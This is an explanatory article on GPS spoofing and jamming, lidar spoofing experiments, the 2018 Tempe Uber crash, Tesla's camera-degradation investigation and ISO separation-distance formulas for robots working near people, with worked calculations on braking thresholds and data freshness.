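Most spoofing of airliners is a side effect of military defences against drones, according to OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Telegraph. It lists 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. One day a year is a small sample, but the 2024 figure is close to another estimate. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a workgroup that counted 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, or about 1,370 a day. It also reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. Interference includes jamming, which blocks signals without replacing them.

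EASA, the European aviation regulator, revised its safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* in July 2026, adding standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference. EASA says on its website that jamming and spoofing are becoming more severe and sophisticated. In the 2024 version of the bulletin, it had already rated spoofing as riskier than jamming because crews find it harder to detect.

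Unlike a spoofed receiver, a jammed one stops giving a position, so the crew knows to use something else. On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft near the Netherlands had degraded navigation for some 20 minutes, and Dutch air traffic control named deliberate jamming as the likely cause, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). Seven flights approaching Amsterdam had trouble with satellite navigation, but all landed safely with help from controllers.

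Jamming can also make spoofing easier. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, written by a workgroup in 2024, tells pilots that a typical encounter begins with jamming, which makes the receiver more vulnerable. A Kalman filter's gate also widens while it goes without satellite readings, so it can accept a larger error in the first false position.

Georgia Tech researchers studied 367,000 vessels and identified 22 spoofing hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, illustrates the study with the MSC Antonia, which ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025. A grounding can have many causes, so the hot spots are stronger evidence. Interference also occurs far from war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that it affected seven ships approaching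 Long Beach, California, on the night of 29 January 2026.

A false position or time spreads to every system that uses it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists the flight management computer, the terrain warning system and the transmitter that reports the aircraft's position as affected. In its slides, Boeing (2026) adds false weather displays, lost satellite communications and missing or invalid text messages between pilots and controllers. Boeing also warns that the aircraft may receive misleading guidance without any alert. Several aircraft systems check satellite positions against other sensors, but Boeing notes that engineers designed these checks for signal failures and that nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing.

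False terrain warnings are especially dangerous because they can undermine trust in real ones. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can trigger a warning to climb when the aircraft is over open sea. According to RNTF's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, the American regulator's interference guide lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the effects on pilots.

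A freshness limit can fail when spoofing gives a robot the wrong time. Suppose a robot sets its main clock by satellite, while its camera stamps images with a separate clock. If spoofing moves the main clock back by one second, an image that is 1.2 seconds old appears only 0.2 seconds old. If the main clock jumps forward, every new image looks too old and the robot stops. Designers can avoid both errors by measuring age with an internal clock that no outside signal adjusts.

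### After the real signal returns

AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports from the same guide that the effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. Many inertial systems use satellite positions to correct their slow drift, so a false position can enter the inertial estimate too. techntrek's *Space Tech* (2026), a personal blog that quotes the guide, adds that the inertial system may keep giving a wrong position until someone realigns it.

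The gate can prolong the error after spoofing ends. Suppose slow spoofing has left the low-variance filter five metres off, and its variance again grows by 0.01 square metres per second. When the real signal returns, the residual is five metres and the gate is 0.22 metres wide. If the filter accepted no other readings, it would reject correct satellite positions for about 11 minutes, until its growing variance had widened the gate enough to admit one.

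Designers could shorten this by accepting any reading after a fixed period of disagreement. Schiaparelli's software had such a rule for its radar, and it led to a crash because the lander's attitude estimate was wrong. The same rule would also let a spoofer get false positions accepted by sending them until the period ended.

A safer method is to stop using satellite positions once the controller detects spoofing, and go back to an estimate from before the attack. The controller should accept satellite positions again only after they have agreed for some time with a source that the spoofer couldn't influence. In a car, this source could be the lidar map. An aircraft could use ground radio beacons or an inertial unit that never takes satellite corrections. Such a unit can drift by kilometres over a long flight, so it would reveal a satellite position that is wrong by 100 kilometres but not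 one that is wrong by a kilometre.

The controller also has to decide how far back to go, since a slow attack begins well before the alarm. In the Norwegian recording, the clock was already wrong by 310 to 3,700 nanoseconds when the comparison between satellites raised the alarm. The range is wide because the calculated error depends on how Baweja estimates the correct time. Power grids and mobile networks may allow an error of only 1,000 nanoseconds.

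Baweja proposes freezing the correction at the alarm and letting the receiver's own oscillator keep time. He calculates that this would add about 114 nanoseconds of error if the receiver recovered within a second, and 458 if it took a minute. With a stricter safety margin, the one-minute figure rises to 1,844. These numbers exclude the error from before the alarm, and nobody has yet checked them against an independent clock in the field. A receiver that also stored its clock corrections from the previous half hour could go back to one from before the attack, which began less than 20 minutes before the alarm.

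## Cameras and lidar in conflict: spoofing experiments and the 2018 Tempe crash

When a satellite receiver and a lidar map give different positions for a car, the controller can use a point between the two. It can't average the readings when the lidar detects a person in the road and the camera detects nothing. Voting, which is used for airflow sensors, can't break a tie between two sensors either. The car must either slow down, at the risk of braking for nothing (phantom braking), or drive on, at the risk of hitting someone.

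### Setting the threshold from the costs

The braking threshold follows from the cost of each mistake, as it did for a drone deciding whether to stop its propellers. Let *p* be the chance that a person is in the car's path, and assume that braking hard would prevent the collision. Driving on then has the higher expected cost when:

*p* > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of hitting a person)

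Suppose hitting a person is 500 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. The car should then brake whenever the probability that someone is in the road exceeds 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2 per cent, so it should brake even when it is 99 per cent certain that the road is empty.

To find *p* when the sensors conflict, the controller can start with the odds that a person is there and multiply them once for each sensor. The multiplier is the probability of that sensor's output if a person is there, divided by its probability if nobody is. Suppose there is a person in the car's path in one second out of 10,000. The lidar detects 95 per cent of people and falsely detects one in 0.1 per cent of the remaining seconds, so a detection multiplies the odds by 950. The camera misses 1 per cent of people by day and 30 per cent at night:

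| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before either sensor reports | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Lidar detects a person | × 950 | × 950 |
| Camera detects nothing | × 0.01 | × 0.3 |
| Resulting chance of a person | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The car should brake hard at night but not by day, when it could still slow down gently. If slowing gently does a hundredth of the harm of a needless emergency stop and avoids a tenth of the harm of a collision, it is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is above 0.02 per cent.

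The camera detects no one in either column, but this is much weaker evidence of an empty road at night, when the camera is more likely to miss someone who is there. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors err independently, which is untrue in thick fog.

With a threshold this low, the car would make a needless emergency stop about every 17 minutes at night, because the lidar in the example produces 3.6 false detections an hour. The harms assumed for a needless stop and a collision still justify the threshold, since in ten hours the car would make 36 needless stops and brake for about one real person whom the camera had missed. But passengers wouldn't accept so many stops, and the car's developers would be tempted to suppress the braking. Requiring a detection to persist for a tenth of a second before the car brakes would remove many false alarms, and at 72 km/h the car would travel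 only two metres in that time.

### Making obstacles appear and disappear

A lidar outputs a point cloud, a set of points where its laser pulses seem to have hit a surface. Software groups these points into objects. Early spoofing experiments added false points to the cloud. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), researchers demonstrated this in 2015 and again in 2017 on a lidar that wasn't connected to a driving system.

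*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) applied the 2017 method to Baidu's Apollo self-driving system and found that its neural network was hard to fool with false points alone. The study then searched by computer for patterns of false points that the network would classify as an obstacle. The survey reports a claimed success rate of 75 per cent. The 2017 and 2019 experiments used the same older lidar model, so they provided little evidence about newer ones.

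Takami Sato of the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues tested nine commercial lidars in a study presented in 2024, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, which blocks attacks that depend on a predictable scan, but the team still hid real objects, including five cars, by flooding part of the lidar's view with false signals.

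Sato, Suzuki and colleagues moved these tests to a private road for *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). A car with a lidar on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane, at 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. Earlier experiments on moving targets had not exceeded 5 km/h.

Some of the lidars tested had pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own pulses. Manufacturers added it to prevent interference between nearby lidars. In stationary tests on two of these lidars, the 2024 attack removed at most 20 per cent of the points, far below the roughly 95 per cent needed to hide a person. A third lidar had simpler fingerprinting that didn't stop the attack. The team then developed a stronger attack, which removed at least 96 per cent of the points on the first two.

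At 60 km/h, the software failed to detect the pedestrian this often:

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attacked | No fingerprinting: not attacked | Fingerprinting: stronger attack | Fingerprinting: not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The first lidar result is alarming. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. A car that first detected the pedestrian 20 metres away and took half a second to react would still be travelling at about 39 km/h when it reached them.

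The last row is much less informative for the lidar with fingerprinting, because the software missed the person just as often without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at that distance mainly to moments when their attack failed to start, but the detector also performed poorly without an attack. The two lidars used different detection software, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fingerprinting.

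The team also attacked a vehicle that was driven by Autoware and used an older lidar. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist. At 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable car; without the attack, it had stopped seven metres short. The test showed that a false point cloud can cause a collision. Because the vehicle relied on lidar to detect obstacles, the test didn't show what a car would do if its cameras had detected the obstacle.

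*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, explicitly states the same condition, that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision when the lidar dominates the fusion. The numbers from the braking example show why if the sensors are swapped, so that the camera detects a person and the lidar detects nothing. If the lidar normally misses 1 per cent of people, the chance that someone is there is only 0.1 per cent, and the car doesn't brake hard. But if the controller detects that something is swamping the lidar, the lidar's failure to detect anyone is no longer evidence of an empty road. The multiplier for the lidar result becomes 1 instead of 0.01, the chance rises to about 9 per cent, and the car should brake.

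Such an attack may be easier to detect than to undo. Sato and colleagues think software could detect the random pattern it leaves in the point cloud, and they suggest slowing down as a simple response. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the attacked point cloud as close to random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the fuller signal the lidar receives before reducing it to points. Until such methods prove reliable on the road, the controller should mark the affected area as unknown rather than empty, since the attacker wants it treated as empty.

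### Tempe: one pedestrian, three classes

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved no attack and no reported sensor failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what its program did:

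| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
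| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The program predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated an unknown object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would usually follow that lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road between crosswalks only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it did not do so with Herzberg.

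The pedestrian's changing position alone would have shown that she was crossing, however the software classified her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for 1.3 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.5 metres per second to move about 2 metres closer to the car's lane. The car was then 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up, but the car still needed about 42 metres to stop. It could have stopped in time if it had begun to brake by about 2.2 seconds before impact.

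This suggests that any controller that classifies objects must not discard evidence of an obstacle because it is unsure what the obstacle is. Suppose the software gives a 40 per cent chance that an object is a vehicle, 35 per cent that it is a bicycle, 24 per cent that it is something else and 1 per cent that nothing is there. No class reaches 50 per cent, but the chance that there is an obstacle is 99 per cent. The controller should use the 99 per cent figure to decide whether to slow down, and can use the class to help predict where the object will go.

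After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. But if the software mistakes two objects for one, such as a signpost and a cyclist passing behind it, their combined positions can imply a movement that neither made. The controller therefore has to check whether a new detection fits the object's previous motion, but a change of class alone isn't a good reason to discard the earlier positions. More broadly, Ma and colleagues find that in many robots and vehicles, perception software rarely passes its uncertainty to the planner, so the planner treats uncertain estimates as certain when the machine should slow down or look again.

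### The second in which the car did not brake

When the program finally determined that Herzberg was in the car's path, it calculated that avoiding her would take harder braking than it allowed. This triggered what Uber called action suppression. The program withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the second began.

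Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays a report, based on two anonymous sources at the company, that Uber had also made the system less sensitive to unidentified objects. The concern about needless braking was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to phantom braking, but they show what can happen when a car slows unexpectedly.

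The delay was a confirmation time, and at that speed the car travelled about 19 metres during it. When the delay ended, the program could not prevent the collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

If the car had braked at the maximum force Uber allowed as soon as the program recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 56 km/h. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped little unless Uber had also let braking build up faster.

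Slowing down can also prevent a collision even if the car doesn't stop, because it gives the pedestrian time to walk clear. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber's program switched off whenever the program was driving. In the simulation, the system started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably optimistic.

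Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and let its own program brake up to its limit even when braking could not prevent a collision.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed. The company relied on the operator as the fallback for a known limit of its software, but she was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

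### Do more sensors create more danger?

In 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that adding lidar and radar to cameras reduces safety because the sensors can conflict and the car then has to decide which to follow. Developers that use all three, such as Waymo, argue that the combination is safer because different types of sensor fail in different conditions. A camera needs light, for example, while a lidar supplies its own, and radar works in fog that blocks both.

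Musk's concern is valid because every extra sensor produces its own false alarms. Sato and colleagues, who study lidar's weaknesses, also caution that adding sensors raises costs and may create new ways to attack the car. They say sensor fusion generally makes a car more robust but is currently far from a sufficient defence.

But a car with fewer sensors can still be uncertain about what is on the road. In Tempe, every classification after the first came from the lidar, so most of the contradictions were between successive lidar results. A camera-only car can face the same problem when it detects a person in one image but not in the next.

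If the controller in the braking example knows how often each sensor errs in the current conditions, an extra sensor can't make its decisions worse on average, because the controller can give a useless one a multiplier of 1. If it overestimates a sensor's reliability, for example by trusting a jammed lidar, the extra data can cause a crash. Musk's argument is therefore strongest against poorly designed fusion and weak against redundancy itself, because a camera-only car has no other type of sensor to detect what its cameras miss.

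The best evidence would be a comparison of the same driving software with and without radar or lidar, on the same roads and in the same weather. Neither the Tempe crash nor the spoofing experiments provide one. Tesla may have relevant data, because it moved to cameras alone in 2021, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has asked for its validation tests from before and after the change. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title suggests that radar helped, but it isn't evidence of how much.

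### Cameras that must detect their own blindness

That request is part of an investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when its cameras can't see well enough. Fog, glare and airborne dust can hide a car or a person so that the software finds no obstacle in the image. The software needs a separate estimate of how far the cameras can see so that it doesn't treat such an image as evidence of a clear road.

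NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The software allegedly failed to detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion in these documents, and an open investigation doesn't establish a defect.

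Carscoops' *Feds Expand Tesla FSD Investigation After Visibility Failures* reports that Tesla developed its degradation detection after dropping radar and began work on an update in June 2024, after a report of a fatal crash the previous November. The update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

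The distance at which cameras can detect an obstacle sets a maximum safe speed. If they can detect one 50 metres away in fog, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, software that reacts in one second can stop the car within that distance from about 69 km/h. If the car depends on a driver who takes three seconds to notice a warning and brake, the limit falls to about 45 km/h. At higher speeds, a warning that comes only when the cameras can no longer detect the road therefore comes too late.

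How noticeable the warning is matters for the same reason. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks Tesla to assess public statements about the software, including the company's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to watch the road in fog.

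A more sensitive detector would warn drivers earlier, but it would also produce more false warnings and needless slowdowns. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide, by 12 August 2026, the thresholds it uses, the numbers of correct and false detections, and any increase in missed hazards caused by updates meant to reduce false braking. Those figures would show how Tesla has balanced missed detections against false ones. Vehicles with other types of sensor still need such a detector, as Zoox's recall over smoke illustrates, but the additional sensors give the controller another way to detect that its cameras no longer show the road.

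## Robot arms near people: turning data age into a safe distance

A robot arm with someone working beside it must move slowly enough to stop within the space its sensors have shown to be clear. The same rule limits the speed of a car whose cameras can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead in fog. For industrial arms, standards bodies have turned this rule into a formula that engineers use to decide how far away people must be. The formula also gives a freshness limit for readings of a person's position.

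In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a version with three areas around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the green area, slows when someone enters the yellow one and stops when they enter the red one. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) instead reduces the speed gradually across the slow zone. If the stop zone ends 1 metre from the robot and the slow zone ends at 2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

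### The protective distance

The size of the stop zone comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines the protective distance, the smallest gap allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot, as:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

- *S*h is human travel, the distance the person can cover towards the robot while it reacts and stops.
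- *S*r is the robot's travel towards the person during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- *S*s is the stopping distance, which the robot covers while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- *Z*r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

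If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025). The paper also gives the usual intrusion allowance for light beams, 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. For a sensor that reliably detects objects of 30 millimetres or more, the allowance is 128 millimetres.

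Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The arm needs 0.10 seconds to react and another 0.30 to stop:

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × (0.10 + 0.30) | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.10 | 0.10 m |
| Stopping distance | | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and both uncertainties | | 0.20 m |
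| Protective distance | | 1.09 m |

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. Annex L of that standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), covers the separation distance and is normative, so anyone claiming compliance must follow it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the annex's formulas to the specification, which had been only informative. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete installation can be safe for people to share. The formula is consistent with this, since the same arm needs a longer protective distance when its sensor is slower.

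### From a distance to a freshness limit

If the reaction time runs from the moment of measurement, it is the age of the reading when the robot starts to brake. The formula then becomes:

distance = (person's speed + robot's speed) × age + person's speed × stopping time + stopping distance + allowances

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses nearly this form, with separate terms for the sensor's time and the computer's time. In the example, the gap can close at 2.6 metres per second before braking begins, so another 0.10 seconds of data age adds 0.26 metres and raises the protective distance to 1.35 metres.

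Solving for age gives the freshness limit:

longest age = (available distance − person's speed × stopping time − stopping distance − allowances) ÷ (person's speed + robot's speed)

With 1.5 metres available, the total delay can be at most (1.5 − 0.48 − 0.15 − 0.20) ÷ 2.6, or about 0.26 seconds. The arm takes 0.10 seconds to react, which leaves about 0.16 seconds for further data age.

The result changes with the robot's speed and the person's distance. If the arm always brakes at the same rate, its stopping time grows in proportion to its speed and its stopping distance with the square of its speed:

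| Robot's speed | Person at 1.0 m | Person at 1.5 m | Person at 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 249 ms | 487 ms | 725 ms |
| 1.0 m/s | 65 ms | 258 ms | 450 ms |
| 2.0 m/s | None | None | 67 ms |

"None" means the arm is moving too fast for that distance even if its data has no age. A single limit of 250 milliseconds for the whole robot would be too long in five of the nine cases and needlessly strict in most of the others. A limit of 65 milliseconds would be strict enough for every case that has a limit, but it would stop a slow arm that could safely use data more than ten times as old. Different parts of one arm also need different limits, because the elbow may be closer to a person than the tool is but moving more slowly or away from that person.

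When data is late, the controller can slow the arm instead of stopping it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves the formula for speed to find the arm's maximum safe speed at the current distance. In the example, an arm with a person 0.8 metres away may move at 0.65 metres per second if its data is 0.10 seconds old, and at 0.38 metres per second if it is 0.20 seconds old. This keeps the arm useful during a brief delay, so designers aren't tempted to set a generous freshness limit to reduce stops.

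### What counts as age

ISO's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024), the general standard for placing sensors around machines, defines response time as the maximum time from the event that triggers a safeguard until the safeguard reaches its intended state. The count therefore starts when the person moves, even if no sensor has yet recorded it. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, the longest times might be:

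| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | 33 ms |
| Exposure and readout | 20 ms |
| Finding the person in the image | 60 ms |
| Queueing behind other work | 40 ms |
| Network | 5 ms |
| Safety controller and start of braking | 40 ms |
| Total | 198 ms |

If the safety controller timestamps each message on arrival, it counts only the last 40 milliseconds of the 198-millisecond total. At a closing speed of 2.6 metres per second, the missing 158 milliseconds make its protective distance 0.41 metres too short. A learned program that is slow to compute each movement would add to the total.

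Timestamping at the camera avoids this but requires the camera's and controller's clocks to be synchronised. Suppose the camera's clock gains 20 microseconds on the controller's every second. After an hour it is 72 milliseconds ahead, and an image that is 200 milliseconds old appears to be 128 milliseconds old. After three hours, an image of the same age appears to come from 16 milliseconds in the future. Software can easily recognise a negative age as a clock fault, but by then the controller has spent hours using images that were older than they appeared.

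Engineers can measure the full delay without synchronizing the clocks of the robot and the vision computer. Bricher and Müller had the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera. The vision computer checked for the flash, ran its usual search for people and then sent the arm a command to slow down. Since the sequence began and ended at the robot, the robot's clock could time all of it. The longest delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice before the arm responded.

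### Ingenuity's sixth flight

A wrong timestamp can also mislead a controller that never checks the age of its data, because the controller uses the timestamp to predict what the sensor should have measured. This happened to the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains that the onboard computer estimated position, speed and tilt from an inertial unit's measurements of acceleration and rotation. A downward-looking camera took 30 images of the ground a second to correct the drift in this estimate. For each image, the computer used the timestamp to predict where known features such as rocks should appear, then corrected the estimate using the difference between their predicted and actual positions.

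About 54 seconds into the flight, near the end of a 150-metre leg at 4 metres per second, the system lost one image. Every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp, so the computer compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, until shortly before it landed.

NASA doesn't give the size of the timing error. If it was one image interval (33 milliseconds), the helicopter would have moved 13 centimetres between the assumed and actual times. A constant offset would have been fairly harmless in steady flight. But the apparent error changed whenever the helicopter sped up or tilted, and the controller responded by speeding up and tilting again.

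Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. NASA credits a generous stability margin, which let the helicopter tolerate large errors, including errors in timing. Without such a margin, late corrections can make the swings grow, as with the warehouse robot that steered by old position data. It also helped that the computer stopped using the camera in the last phase of descent and relied on the inertial unit alone. NASA chose this to keep the estimate smooth near the ground, but it also removed the source of the false corrections, so the swinging stopped.

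A freshness limit might not have caught the fault, since each wrong timestamp could still have looked recent. A better check is for the camera to attach a sequence number and the exposure time to each image. If image 1,620 is missing, the controller can then detect the gap, and image 1,621 keeps its own timestamp. The controller can also compare the camera with the inertial unit. If shifting all the image timestamps by the same few milliseconds removes most of the residuals, the clock is probably wrong and the estimate may be sound.

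### Delays in practice

Bricher and Müller tested four kinds of image-recognition software with an arm that tightened screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. They timed each program for five minutes. The longest delays added less than 1.4 metres to the protective distance, which corresponds to less than 0.9 seconds at walking speed. That is still a large addition for an arm with a reach of about 1 metre. The program that identified individual body parts had a high delay but gave the shortest average working time, more than 15 per cent below that of a standard laser scanner.

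The test involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller say their system is not certified or ready for use. Safety standards require using the worst-case delay, but five minutes of timing can't reveal a delay that occurs once a day. The system allows only 5 millimetres for the robot's own movement. This covers the 3 milliseconds between reading the arm's position and calculating the distance, but not the time a command to slow down takes to reach the arm.

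Published safe distances can be much shorter when they leave out the sensor's delay. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm moving at up to 5 metres per second, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position. The calculation assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of the arm's controller. A camera system that took another 200 milliseconds to detect the person would add 1.32 metres. The stopping distance of 50 millimetres also looks too small, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second in the stated 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres.

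The assumed walking speed matters as much. For an arm that gently pushes itself away from people's hands, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that a person approaches at only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. At the usual 1.6 metres per second, the protective distance would be 18 centimetres longer. The study measured how long the arm spent closer to people than its protective distance. This measure is useful for comparing settings, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm could have stopped in time.

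Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) object in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that assuming a constant walking speed causes unnecessary stops. Their controller uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would get during a worst-case stop. A version that adjusted the arm's speed and limited its detours had 63 per cent less average path error than their other version.

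This can recover much of the lost space, but the measured motion is also out of date, and someone who was standing still in the last image may since have stepped forward. A compromise is to assume the greatest acceleration a person could manage. At 3 metres per second squared, a person starting from a standstill covers 0.24 metres in the example's 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.64 metres at a constant walking speed. The protective distance falls from 1.09 to 0.69 metres and still allows for the person starting to move.

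### People the sensors miss

The formula uses the distance to a person, so it gives no protection if the robot hasn't detected one. Bricher and Müller report that the software failed to recognise a human body in certain poses. If a controller treats that result as an empty workspace, it may speed up the arm with someone within reach. A laser scanner that stops the arm for any object avoids this mistake, but trolleys and other machines also trigger it. Ignoring such objects accounts for much of the time that recognition software saves, but it also makes failing to recognise a person more dangerous.

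The uncertainty term *Z*d covers only the sensor's normal error, perhaps 15 centimetres, while a spoofed sensor may place a person 2 metres too far away or remove them from the image. Raising *Z*d to 2 metres would keep the arm stopped most of the day. A controller can do better by measuring the available distance to the nearest point it can't confirm is empty. If a stack of boxes hides everything more than 0.8 metres from the arm, the controller should assume someone is standing just behind the boxes and limit the arm to 0.65 metres per second. This protects against blocked views and detected interference, but detecting a convincing false image of an empty floor would still require a second, independent sensor.

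People may also move faster than the formula assumes. ISO's standard for positioning safeguards excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 metres per second towards the arm in the example would need a gap of 1.65 metres instead of 1.09. A factory can set rules and train its staff, but visitors to a shop or home may run.

### Robots that fall when they stop

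A fixed arm normally becomes harmless when it loses power, because its brakes lock the joints, but a two-legged robot must keep moving its joints to stay upright. If a safety system cuts power to a 1.6-metre-tall robot because a person is 1.09 metres away, the robot can fall on them. The formula has no term for a falling robot, and the positioning standard excludes falls due to gravity.

Stopping while still powered takes longer and is harder to predict. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when a person crosses it. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing program and on where it is in its stride. Suppose the robot walks towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second while a person approaches at 1.6. If the robot needs 1.0 second to stop, the curtain must be at least 2.1 metres away,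 plus the intrusion allowance. If it needs 1.5 seconds at an awkward point in its stride, the 2.1 metres becomes 3.15. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time it measured and calls the result a bound, not a certified distance. According to the paper, established methods can assess the sensors and the safety controller, but it claims no certification for the robot's own reaction.

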